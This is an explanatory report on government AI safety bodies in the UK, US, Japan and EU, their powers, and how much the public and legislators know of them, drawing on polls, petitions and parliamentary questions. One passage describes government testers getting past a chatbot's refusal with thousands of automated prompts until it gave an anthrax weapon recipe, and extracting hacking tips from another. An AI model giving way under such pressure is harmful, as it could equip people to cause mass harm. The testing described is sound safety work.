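# Public awareness of government AI safety bodies and its part in democratic oversight

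## What are government AI safety bodies, and what counts as knowing about them?

Government AI safety bodies are state bodies that evaluate advanced AI models or advise governments on the risks those models pose. The UK and the United States founded theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and several other countries have since set up their own. The bodies deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The bodies' official names differ by country, and some have changed more than once.

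Government AI safety bodies spend public money and advise elected politicians on products in everyday use. This raises the questions of who knows about these bodies, and whether voters and their representatives can hold them to account if few people have heard of them. The answers depend on what the bodies do and what counts as knowing about them.

### How a government tests a model

A government team needs access to a model before it can test it. Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download, so the team can test them without permission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to NIST, it evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

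Most leading American models are closed. They run on the developer's own servers, so a government can test one before release only if the developer gives it access. This access is voluntary when no law requires it. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that US CAISI signed voluntary access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and some joint research.

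Testers then check whether the model has dangerous capabilities that could help somebody do serious harm, and how strong the safeguards are that are supposed to stop it from helping. To test capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. A New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express describes a test of safeguards. Four experts at the institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

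The testers share such findings with the developer, whose engineers try to fix the fault and report back. The testers also inform ministers and the national security agencies. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from frontier models. He asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it went online the next day.

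Only part of the work becomes public this way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access, and it released findings within six days. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, the New York Times reported, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train and build their top models.

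The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also does research that isn't tied to a particular product. It lists work on whether people can keep control of AI systems that misbehave and on how AI might sway people's views. It gives out more than £15 million in grants and publishes its testing software for others to use. It does not approve models for sale or forbid their release.

### Foundings, new names and a new department

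The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The US government announced its AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Japan set up its institute in February 2024.

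An international network followed at the invitation of the United States and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a set of slides introducing the Japanese institute, lists ten members: the United States, the UK, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The network, which the UK now coordinates, began as a network of "AI safety institutes" and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

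The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names, within four months of each other. Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In his statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented the change as a clarification, saying that the institute had always concentrated on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and that questions of free speech and bias belonged elsewhere in his department. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He cited no survey, and it is unclear how he knew what the public expected.

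The American change was more overtly political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre would replace the safety institute. The department complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*).

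In July 2026 the UK government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the AI Security Institute, with its name unchanged, to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the Prime Minister. Responsibility for AI strategy moved there too. The government announced the changes in *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, and by November the institute's official page listed it under the Cabinet Office.

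### Where the US body stands

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. By mid-October US CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. The changes probably make the body harder to recognise. US CAISI is still the more convenient label.

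Its stated job has changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is still the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test their models. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and studies foreign adversaries' models. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, an unusual duty for a body that many people would take to be a safety inspector.

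CAISI's leadership is unsettled. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The post still had no permanent holder in early November.

It is less clear who the centre answers to. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, it was to report to the President and his chief of staff, and Trump did not specify its authority or oversight duties. Its three other senior officials come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department,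 and no published document formally places US CAISI under the task force.

Other officials also connect the centre to the White House. Eight days after that announcement, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters attributed the story to the news site The Information and could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Cairncross lost his job the same month, according to Hindustan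 Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The centre formally belongs to NIST but seems to take direction from the White House in practice, though the evidence for that direction comes largely from unnamed people.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but a list of NIST news items in mid-November included guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The centre does appear to have stopped publishing reports on how particular models perform, and members of Congress began asking about those in August.

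### Who can compel a developer

Neither UK AISI nor US CAISI can force a developer to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British safeguards. UK AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, and its access to models came into dispute in 2026. In the US, a June 2026 executive order aimed to give the government a clearer view of models before release, but NIST still describes its agreements with developers as voluntary.

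The EU AI Office is a different sort of body, a part of the European Commission with legal powers under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts that work to the Office. The Office can demand documents and, if those do not settle the matter, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

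Japan's institute is at the other end. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in it, along with five research and technical bodies. Its secretariat is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. AISI Japan describes its role as supporting government and industry. It mainly produces guides, for example on how to attack one's own AI system to find its weaknesses.

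| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office (since July 2026) | None in statute | None; voluntary access | £66m a year | More than 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI (now CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive decision | None; voluntary agreements | $10m a year | No confirmed figure |
| Japan AISI | Secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government strategy names it as the central body for AI safety | None stated; guidance and evaluation methods | Not stated in its 2026 overview | Not stated in its 2026 overview |
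| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Can demand information, evaluate models, order restrictions or recall; the Commission can fine | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure |

The UK figures come from the institute's own description, written before its move. The US budget figure comes from the Associated Press, which put it at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. UK AISI is well funded by the standards of these bodies, but it has to ask for cooperation because it has no legal power to require it.

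Some governments want to change this by creating separate regulators rather than turning their institutes into regulators. The Commons committee proposed a statutory regulator, with UK AISI supplying technical evidence. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, and proposed a new regulator to enforce the rule, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Neither plan was law at the start of December.

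### Four levels of knowing

"Knowing about" a body like this can mean at least four things. Name recognition means that a person says they have heard of the body when shown its name. Unaided recall is harder because the person has to produce the name without seeing it, for example when asked which part of government tests AI models. Substantive knowledge means correct beliefs about what the body does, what powers it has and who it answers to. An informed judgement of performance is a view of how well the body does its job, based on evidence about its work.

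A nurse in Leeds might see a news item about the letter to the Prime Minister and, a week later, tick the AI Security Institute on a pollster's list of public bodies. Her answer is truthful and counts towards name recognition. Without the list, she might have said "the AI regulator" or given the old name, and whoever coded the answers would have to decide whether to accept that. She might also believe that the institute licenses models as a medicines regulator licenses drugs, so that none reaches her phone without official approval.

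Her mistake is understandable, because many public bodies do work that way and politicians have spent months calling for an AI regulator with the power to block a release. But it undermines any judgement she then makes. As long as nothing goes wrong, she may feel safer than she has reason to, because she thinks someone has approved the chatbot she uses. If a model then helps a criminal, she will blame the institute for letting it through, though it had no power to stop the release. Her complaint might fairly go to the developer, or to ministers who never asked Parliament for that power. A survey question on whether the institute is doing a good job would still record her answer.

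People do not always reach these levels in order. Her neighbour may know that the government has a team that tests AI models and cannot ban them, without knowing the team's name. He fails on recognition and recall, but he is arguably better informed than she is for the purpose of holding anyone to account.

Correct beliefs about these bodies can go out of date. In June 2026 it was correct to say that UK AISI belonged to the science and technology department, but by August it no longer was. In the US case, it is hard to determine the correct answer about who is in charge. A survey of substantive knowledge would do better to ask about facts that have not changed since 2023, above all that the UK and US bodies test models but cannot compel developers to submit them.

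An informed judgement also depends on what the body publishes. An outsider can read UK AISI's account of Mythos and form a view of the institute's technical skill. It is much harder to find out how often developers fixed the faults it reported, or what it told ministers in private. US CAISI is even harder to judge because there are few recent test reports, and public interest can't make up for that shortage.

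### The public and policy audiences

What counts as knowing about the institute is different for policy audiences, the people who deal with AI policy for a living. They include legislators and their staff, officials, regulators, journalists, researchers and the AI firms. It is meaningful to find that a member of the public has heard of the institute, but a better test for a member of a technology committee is whether they know that access is voluntary. The members of the Commons committee that listed the missing powers clearly knew this. Their knowledge is little evidence of what the other 600 or so MPs know, and no evidence of what the general public knows.

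A national poll cannot fill the gap, because a sample of one or two thousand would contain only a handful of such people. Policy audiences are also not neutral stand-ins for the public. The AI companies must be among the best informed, since they negotiate the access agreements and receive the test results, and they have their own interests in how these bodies fare. OpenAI, whose models US CAISI exists to test, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

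## How much does the general public know about these bodies?

The level of public awareness is unknown, because there appears to be no published national survey of whether people in the UK, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Singapore or the EU have heard of their own AI safety body. Few people probably have, but this is a guess based on surveys on other subjects.

### Surveys that come close

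Many polls have asked about AI itself, but someone can know a good deal about AI without knowing that a government team tests it. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026. Nearly eight in ten had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, found that awareness of AI had been rising steadily.

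For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024, a year after the government founded its AI safety institute. The survey was a good opportunity to measure public awareness of that body, but its awareness questions covered only eight uses of AI. Say (2025), in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*, reported that 93% of people had heard of driverless cars but only 18% knew about the use of AI for welfare benefits.

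DSIT, the science and technology department that housed UK AISI until July 2026, runs an annual public survey that would be an obvious place to ask whether people have heard of these bodies. The survey already measures awareness of 5G, which 94% of adults had heard of in 2025/26.

*Public Perceptions of the AI system to Support Evacuation* (Yoneyama, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Tokyo residents from December 2023, two months before Japan set up its institute, so it could not measure awareness of that body. About 24% of respondents trusted government offices to manage the risks of AI and 37% did not, a worse result than for universities or companies. Yet 49% said government offices bore a very heavy responsibility for managing those risks, a larger share than for companies or universities. These are attitudes to government in general, and it is hard to know whether people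 would see a specialist institute the same way.

For *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore*, Trajano, Seet and colleagues (2025) asked 1,014 residents in May 2024 how familiar they were with AI, and about 45% said they were somewhat or very familiar with it. The survey also covered use, benefits, harms and trust, but the published results do not cover Singapore's institute. In South Korea, respondents to the pollster Hankook Research's *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (한국리서치, 2025) thought that preparation for AI's potential risks was insufficient, but this finding does not show whether they had heard of the Korean institute.

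The closest thing to a measure of public ignorance comes from Canada, where KPMG (2025) found that 92% of people were unaware of any law, regulation or policy governing AI in their country. Some of them could still have heard of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, because an institute is not a law, regulation or policy. Canada also had no statute dedicated to AI in 2025, so some may have answered no because they knew this.

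### How to measure it

A good survey would start with an open question, such as "Which part of government, if any, tests the most advanced AI models?" This question has to come first because a respondent who has already seen the institute's name on a list can just repeat it.

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has used an open question to ask people which three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI among the three. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. The group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a recent result from 300 participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. With a sample that size, chance alone could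 move the figure by nearly 5 points either way. The group also has an interest in finding that awareness is growing. But its method is sound, and somebody could adapt it for AI safety bodies at little cost.

The survey can then show people a list of names and ask which ones they have heard of. This gives higher figures, partly because seeing a name can jog the memory and partly because some people tick names they have never heard of. They may be careless, unwilling to look ignorant, or confusing one name with another. Pollsters can estimate how often this happens by including a foil, which is an invented name.

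In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology describe a survey they ran with the polling company YouGov in March 2026. They asked 2,187 registered voters, "Which of the following companies have you heard of?" The list contained ten real companies and an invented one, "Moros". Amazon and Google were each familiar to 96% of respondents, while 74% said they had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros.

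A foil rate like this can be used to correct the other figures. Suppose that a share *k* of the public really know a body, and that a share *f* of everyone else ticks it anyway. The share who claim to know it, *p*, is then

p = k + (1 − k) × f

which rearranges to

k = (p − f) / (1 − f).

In an invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they have heard of an AI safety institute, and 12% say yes. With the Caltech foil rate of 1.8%, the corrected share is (0.12 − 0.018) / (1 − 0.018), or about 10.4%. The correction here, about 1.6 points, is smaller than the sampling error on the raw 12%, which is about 2 points either way.

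Correcting for false claims of recognition matters far more for an obscure body. If only 3% claim to have heard of the institute, the correction leaves about 1.2%, less than half. The poll would also have to estimate, from its own respondents, how many people claim to have heard of an invented body. If the same 1,000 people supply both figures, the margin of error on the corrected share is roughly 1.4 points, which is larger than the share itself, so a poll of ordinary size cannot distinguish an institute that 1% of people know from one that nobody knows.

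The formula assumes that people are as likely to tick the real name by mistake as the invented one. This is doubtful for AI safety bodies, because "AI Security Institute" is made of familiar words and sounds like something a government would have, while "Moros" doesn't sound like anything in particular. An invented name such as "National AI Assurance Office" would be a fairer comparison. If 6% of people ticked that, the 12% in the example would shrink to 6.4%. The Caltech figure is probably best treated as a minimum for government bodies, though nobody has tested this.

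False claims may also be more common in some groups than others. Alvarez and colleagues found that voters aged 18 to 30 were about 3 points more likely than those over 65 to say they knew Moros. If a poll found that slightly more young people than pensioners had heard of the institute, false claims could account for the whole difference.

Pollsters also have to choose which name to show, since the US and British bodies have both changed theirs. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) has one name in its headline and another, the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", in the minister's quotation. A pollster could show a renamed body's current name to half the sample and its older name to the other half. The difference between the two groups would give some idea of how much recognition the body lost with the change.

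Recognising a name is the lowest of the four levels of knowing, and a survey needs factual questions to measure the higher ones. Ipsos surveyed 1,189 British adults in early 2024 for *AI skills for life and work*, which the UK government published. All but 34 had heard of AI, but only 17% of the public said they could explain in detail what it is. That 17% is self-reported and may overstate how many people could do so, since saying you can explain something is much easier than explaining it.

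Factual questions can overstate what people know because some people guess correctly. Suppose, to invent another example, that a pollster asks whether the UK institute can stop a company from releasing a model, and 40% correctly say no, 35% say yes and 25% say they don't know. If everyone who said yes was guessing between the two answers, about as many people would have guessed no, leaving only about 5% who knew. But some of those who said yes may sincerely believe that the institute works like a medicines regulator. In that case, fewer of the right answers were guesses, and more than 5% knew. Asking people how sure they are would help distinguish guesses from sincere beliefs.

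### A rough estimate

None of this gives a figure for any real AI safety body, but the related results suggest a plausible range. The most useful comparison in the United States is xAI. Only 15% of voters said they had heard of it, although it sells a chatbot and is backed by one of the world's most famous businessmen. US CAISI has no product, a small budget and a name that keeps changing, so it would be surprising if it were better known than xAI. The comparison isn't perfect, because some people will know the chatbot, Grok, without knowing which company makes it.

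In Britain, 18% of people knew about the use of AI for welfare benefits. This is indirect evidence of how many know about government AI safety bodies, but it suggests that far fewer people know what government does with AI than know about driverless cars.

A reasonable guess for both countries is that fewer than 15% of adults would recognise the name of their AI safety body, after correcting for people who falsely claim to, and that only a few percent could name it unprompted. A properly designed poll could prove these guesses wrong, and should be preferred to them.

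### Support for a body that people have just read about

Polling support for a government AI safety body does not show that people already knew about it. In January 2025, AIPI (2025) asked 1,228 Americans whether they supported giving what was then the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Of these, 56% supported it, 12% opposed it and 32% were not sure. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* accurately reported that a majority backed the move, but a reader could easily conclude that a majority had an opinion of the institute before they were polled.

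The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled people on whether they supported the US AI Safety Institute, but their answers give no reason to think that they had heard of it before. Immediately before asking the question, AIPI told respondents that the institute was part of NIST, that it evaluated the capabilities and risks of AI, and that its mission was to maximise the benefits of AI while reducing harms to national security, public safety and individual rights. Someone who had never heard of the institute could choose "support" simply because this description sounded sensible. AIPI did not ask whether respondents already knew of the institute.

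The 32% who were not sure also doesn't measure how many people were unaware of these bodies. A NIST employee might have been unsure whether legislation was a good idea, and the other 68% could have known only what they read in the survey's paragraph.

The next question in the same poll shows how much support depends on the description. AIPI cut its account of the institute to a single sentence about voluntary safety standards, then described a bill that would make the institute permanent and set up testing facilities, prize competitions and shared datasets. Among the same respondents, support fell from a clear majority to 47%, with 16% opposed and 38% not sure. Some of the drop may be due to the other parts of the bill rather than the shorter description.

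AIPI asked respondents to choose between no regulation and a system in which companies could release a powerful model only after "a government oversight board" had certified it, and 73% chose the certification system. No such board existed, so respondents were judging a proposal. That is reasonable, but it shows that large numbers of people will support an oversight body that does not exist.

The first poll also gave no arguments against the institute, although AIPI did present both sides in some of its other questions. In a June 2026 poll reported in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 1,007 likely voters read that the federal government was working with AI companies to test their most advanced models, and then read arguments for and against this. 59% supported the testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were not sure. AIPI did not name US CAISI, so the poll did not measure whether voters had heard of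 it.

The party split seems to have reversed between the two polls. In January 2025, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted the institute written into law. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported government testing. The Biden administration had founded the institute, and AIPI ran its first poll the week Donald Trump returned to office. By the second poll, Trump's government was doing the testing. One explanation is that many respondents had no settled view of the testers and judged them by the president they worked for.

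This is only a hint, because the questions were different, the second sample was of likely voters, and the party groups were small enough for chance to explain some of the gap. But if it is right, it matters for oversight, because such support would depend very little on how well the institute did its job.

According to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), AIPI was set up both to study public opinion and to advocate AI policies, and it favours regulation. This does not make its figures wrong, and AIPI publishes its full question wording, so readers can see what the 56% had read.

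### A petition with 39 signatures

Another kind of evidence comes from people who bring up the institute without being asked by a pollster. D'Sa's petition, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), asked for UK AISI to have the legal power to evaluate models before release and to block dangerous ones. It opened on Parliament's website on 8 May 2025 and closed on 8 November with 39 signatures. It needed 10,000 for a reply from the government. A stored copy of the UK Parliament page shows 9 signatures, and Parallel Parliament's page of the same title (2025) shows 15, but both date from when the petition was still open.

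The petition on the AI institute got only 39 signatures, but that is weak evidence of how few people know about the institute. Hardly anybody finds a petition by browsing. People sign because a newspaper, a campaign or a friend sends them the link. Repetition.me, a website that tracks petitions, lists one on blockchain and stablecoins with 84,277 signatures. Its supporters were probably better organised, since stablecoins are unlikely to have been two thousand times better known than AI safety. A petition to put the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council into law got 19 signatures, so 39 is fairly high for a petition of this kind.

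Signing is also a poor test of what people know. Someone who knew the institute well might not have signed because they thought it worked better without legal powers, while others may have signed knowing little about it. A later petition, UK Parliament's *AI Regulator Now*, asked for an independent AI regulator. The petitions staff rejected it as too similar and pointed supporters to the petition about the institute. Anyone who followed that advice would have been counted as supporting the institute, even though they had asked for a different body.

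The petitions show that a few members of the public know the institute quite well. D'Sa evidently understood that it had no power to block a release. Another petitioner, whose petition was also rejected, accurately wrote on the UK Parliament website that the UK had no statutory AI law and relied on existing rules, regulators and the AI Security Institute. It is impossible to say how many others know this much.

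### People want oversight, whoever does it

Whatever people know about these bodies, they clearly want someone to oversee AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, which predated ChatGPT. Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and faster development. Global Government Forum's *Most Canadians want government to regulate AI, poll finds* (2025) describes a poll by the market research firm Leger that asked Canadians whether they supported regulation. In 2026, the Angus Reid Institute asked Canadians a harder question, which mentioned that strict rules might slow development, and Western Standard reported the results.

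| Survey | Respondents | Result | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, November 2024 | 72% say laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | Research institutes; the Ada Lovelace Institute argues for stronger regulation |
| Gallup | US adults | 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows; 9% put speed first | Commercial pollster, with a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness |
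| AIPI | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | 65% want compulsory government review before release; 22% want voluntary review | Advocacy group that favours regulation |
| Global Government Forum, on Leger | 1,518 respondents in Canada, August 2025 | 85% support regulation of AI | Commercial market research firm |
| Western Standard, on Angus Reid | Canadians, June 2026 | 68% want heavy regulation even if it slows development; 16% would mostly leave it to companies | Research foundation that describes itself as non-profit and non-partisan |
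| KPMG | Canadians, 2025 | 75% believe regulation is necessary | Consultancy that sells advice on AI |

Some of these publishers could benefit from a high figure. AIPI campaigns for regulation, and KPMG's clients may need help to comply with it. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has more reason to worry about the United States falling behind, but its poll produced one of the largest majorities in the table. The polls' wording differs too much to rank the countries. But pollsters with different interests have all found majorities for oversight, so none of them is likely to have invented the demand.

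The surveys also recruited people differently. NatCen used a panel whose members it selected at random (*How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). AIPI's June 2026 respondents came from panels that anyone can choose to join, and AIPI gave less weight to those who failed its attention checks (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). People who enjoy online surveys may be unusually familiar with technology, which is a moderate problem for a question about regulation and would be a serious one for a question about whether people had heard of an obscure institute.

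Large majorities want governments to oversee AI, but there is no evidence that more than a small minority could name the part of government that tests it. People can want oversight without knowing who provides it, just as most want safe drinking water but could not name the body that inspects it.

These majorities don't necessarily support the existing bodies. The clearest evidence is AIPI's June 2026 poll, in which 65% wanted companies to be required to submit their most advanced models for review, and only 22% preferred the voluntary system that the United States has. AIPI did not ask voters what they thought the current rules were, so the poll doesn't establish that most are dissatisfied with US CAISI's powers. Some may have believed that review was already compulsory and chosen that option to keep things as they were. Those people have no reason to complain to their representatives unless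 they learn that review is voluntary.

The polls are also weak evidence of how much people care, because it is easy to agree with a pollster that AI needs rules. When Trajano and colleagues asked Singapore residents to list in their own words how AI might cause harm, only 2.4% of the answers concerned a lack of regulation or ethics, while 46% concerned scams, cybercrime and similar threats. Few answers about regulation were to be expected, since the question was about harms rather than remedies. Still, the result suggests that many people who support oversight when asked would not bring it up themselves.

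People can want oversight without expecting it to work. In the Angus Reid survey, 74% of Canadians said that no government was equipped to regulate AI fast enough to keep up with the technology, and 14% were confident that governments could. Canada's AI safety institute exists partly to give the government the expertise to keep up, and the minister who launched it said it would be "a key player in building public trust". The pollster did not ask whether respondents had heard of the institute. The 74% may have known about it and been unimpressed, but it seems more likely that most of them had never heard of it.

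## How much do legislators, officials and experts know about them?

Policy audiences have more reason than the general public to know about AI safety bodies, but it is unclear how many do. No published survey appears to have asked legislators, officials, security specialists or firms whether they had heard of UK AISI, US CAISI or a similar body.

Most existing surveys measured what people know about AI in general, or how much confidence they have in institutions. Neither is a good substitute for measuring awareness of the safety bodies themselves. As with the public, respondents may know about AI without knowing who tests it. An MP may also have low confidence in UK AISI because she knows it well and doubts that it can cope without legal powers.

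### Members of Parliament

The most recent published survey of what MPs know about AI seems to date from May 2023, six months before the UK institute was set up. YouGov questioned 108 MPs, about a sixth of the House of Commons, for Appraise, an AI policy network. According to Appraise's *What do MPs think of AI?* (2023), 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. This measures general knowledge of AI, and only roughly, because the MPs rated themselves.

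In the same survey, only 6% of MPs (six or seven people) thought that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*. UKTN reported 7% among Conservatives and 6% among Labour MPs, but one MP changing their answer could reverse the order.

YouGov's sample matched the make-up of the Commons at the time, and the 23% has a margin of error of only about 7 points either way. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because the general election of July 2024 replaced many of the MPs who could have taken part, and those who stayed have since had three years of news about AI. The 6% also doesn't measure confidence in UK AISI, which is not a regulator.

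More recent evidence about MPs is less direct. Hale's *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'* describes research by the consultancy Teneo in which many British technology workers doubted that politicians understood AI. This measures MPs' reputation among people who mostly have little direct contact with them.

By July 2026, more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). These lawmakers are evidently worried about AI, but they could be worried without knowing that the government has an institute working on the problem.

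### What MPs ask ministers

Written questions to ministers are better evidence of what individual MPs know. In July 2025 one MP asked how UK AISI's remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The minister replied that UK AISI researches the risks of advanced AI, while the Turing Institute does broader research, trains people and informs public debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

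The MP clearly recognised both names. It is harder to tell whether he or she knew how the two bodies differed, since MPs often ask questions to get a minister's answer on the record. Confusing them would have been understandable, because UK AISI had put "Security" in its name five months earlier, and the minister added that the government wanted the Turing to move towards national security and defence as well.

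Three days later, according to a UK Parliament page, an MP asked whether the government planned to give UK AISI statutory powers. This is stronger evidence of substantive knowledge, because the question suggests the MP knew the institute lacked such powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them.

In March 2026, an MP asked a more technical question about how UK AISI receives systematic information on incidents involving AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the institute's work with AI developers and its research funding, but did not identify any way for infrastructure operators to report incidents.

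That question may also draw on official text. It describes part of the institute's research in almost exactly the same words as the minister's reply, including the same grammatical error ("as well the propensity"). Either the department copied the MP's wording or both drew on an earlier description. Campaigners also help MPs prepare. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. A well-informed speech or question may therefore reflect an adviser's knowledge rather than the MP's.

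Some MPs have asked about the institute's subject without naming UK AISI. On 20 February 2026 the department received a question about the quality of risk modelling for frontier AI and another about the government's preparations for losing control of an AI system. The minister mentioned the institute in both replies. These MPs may never have heard of it, or they may equally have known it well and wanted to find out what the rest of government was doing.

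Written questions are also a self-selected sample, because MPs with no interest in AI do not ask about it. Counting the MPs who have named the institute in a question or debate since November 2023 would still give a minimum number who know of it. Those MPs would all recognise its name, and could probably recall it without prompting.

### Congress and its staff

The largest survey of a policy audience measured the use of AI. Penta Group, a consultancy, questioned 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten used AI at least once a day, and that 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. These figures don't measure awareness of US CAISI, since people can use AI every day without knowing that US CAISI may have tested the model. But the survey shows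 that pollsters can reach policymakers in large numbers, so a question about US CAISI would be practical.

There is less research on what congressional aides want. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that in a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57% favoured a mixture of federal and state rules on AI and 37% wanted federal rules alone. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the total number of aides at about 12,000, but HillFaith does not give the number who answered. The shares for the four options add up to 100%, so either every respondent had a view or the published figures omit those who had none. An aide's preference for federal rules does not show whether the aide could name the federal body that tests AI.

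People who train congressional staff think the staff know little about AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that aides increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no further direction. The article reports similar concerns from Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute. Hammond's think tank runs a fellowship that teaches AI policy to staff, so he hears from those who need help and has some interest in the gap being large. His account is plausible, but it doesn't show what share of aides it applies to, and it concerns AI policy in general, not US CAISI.

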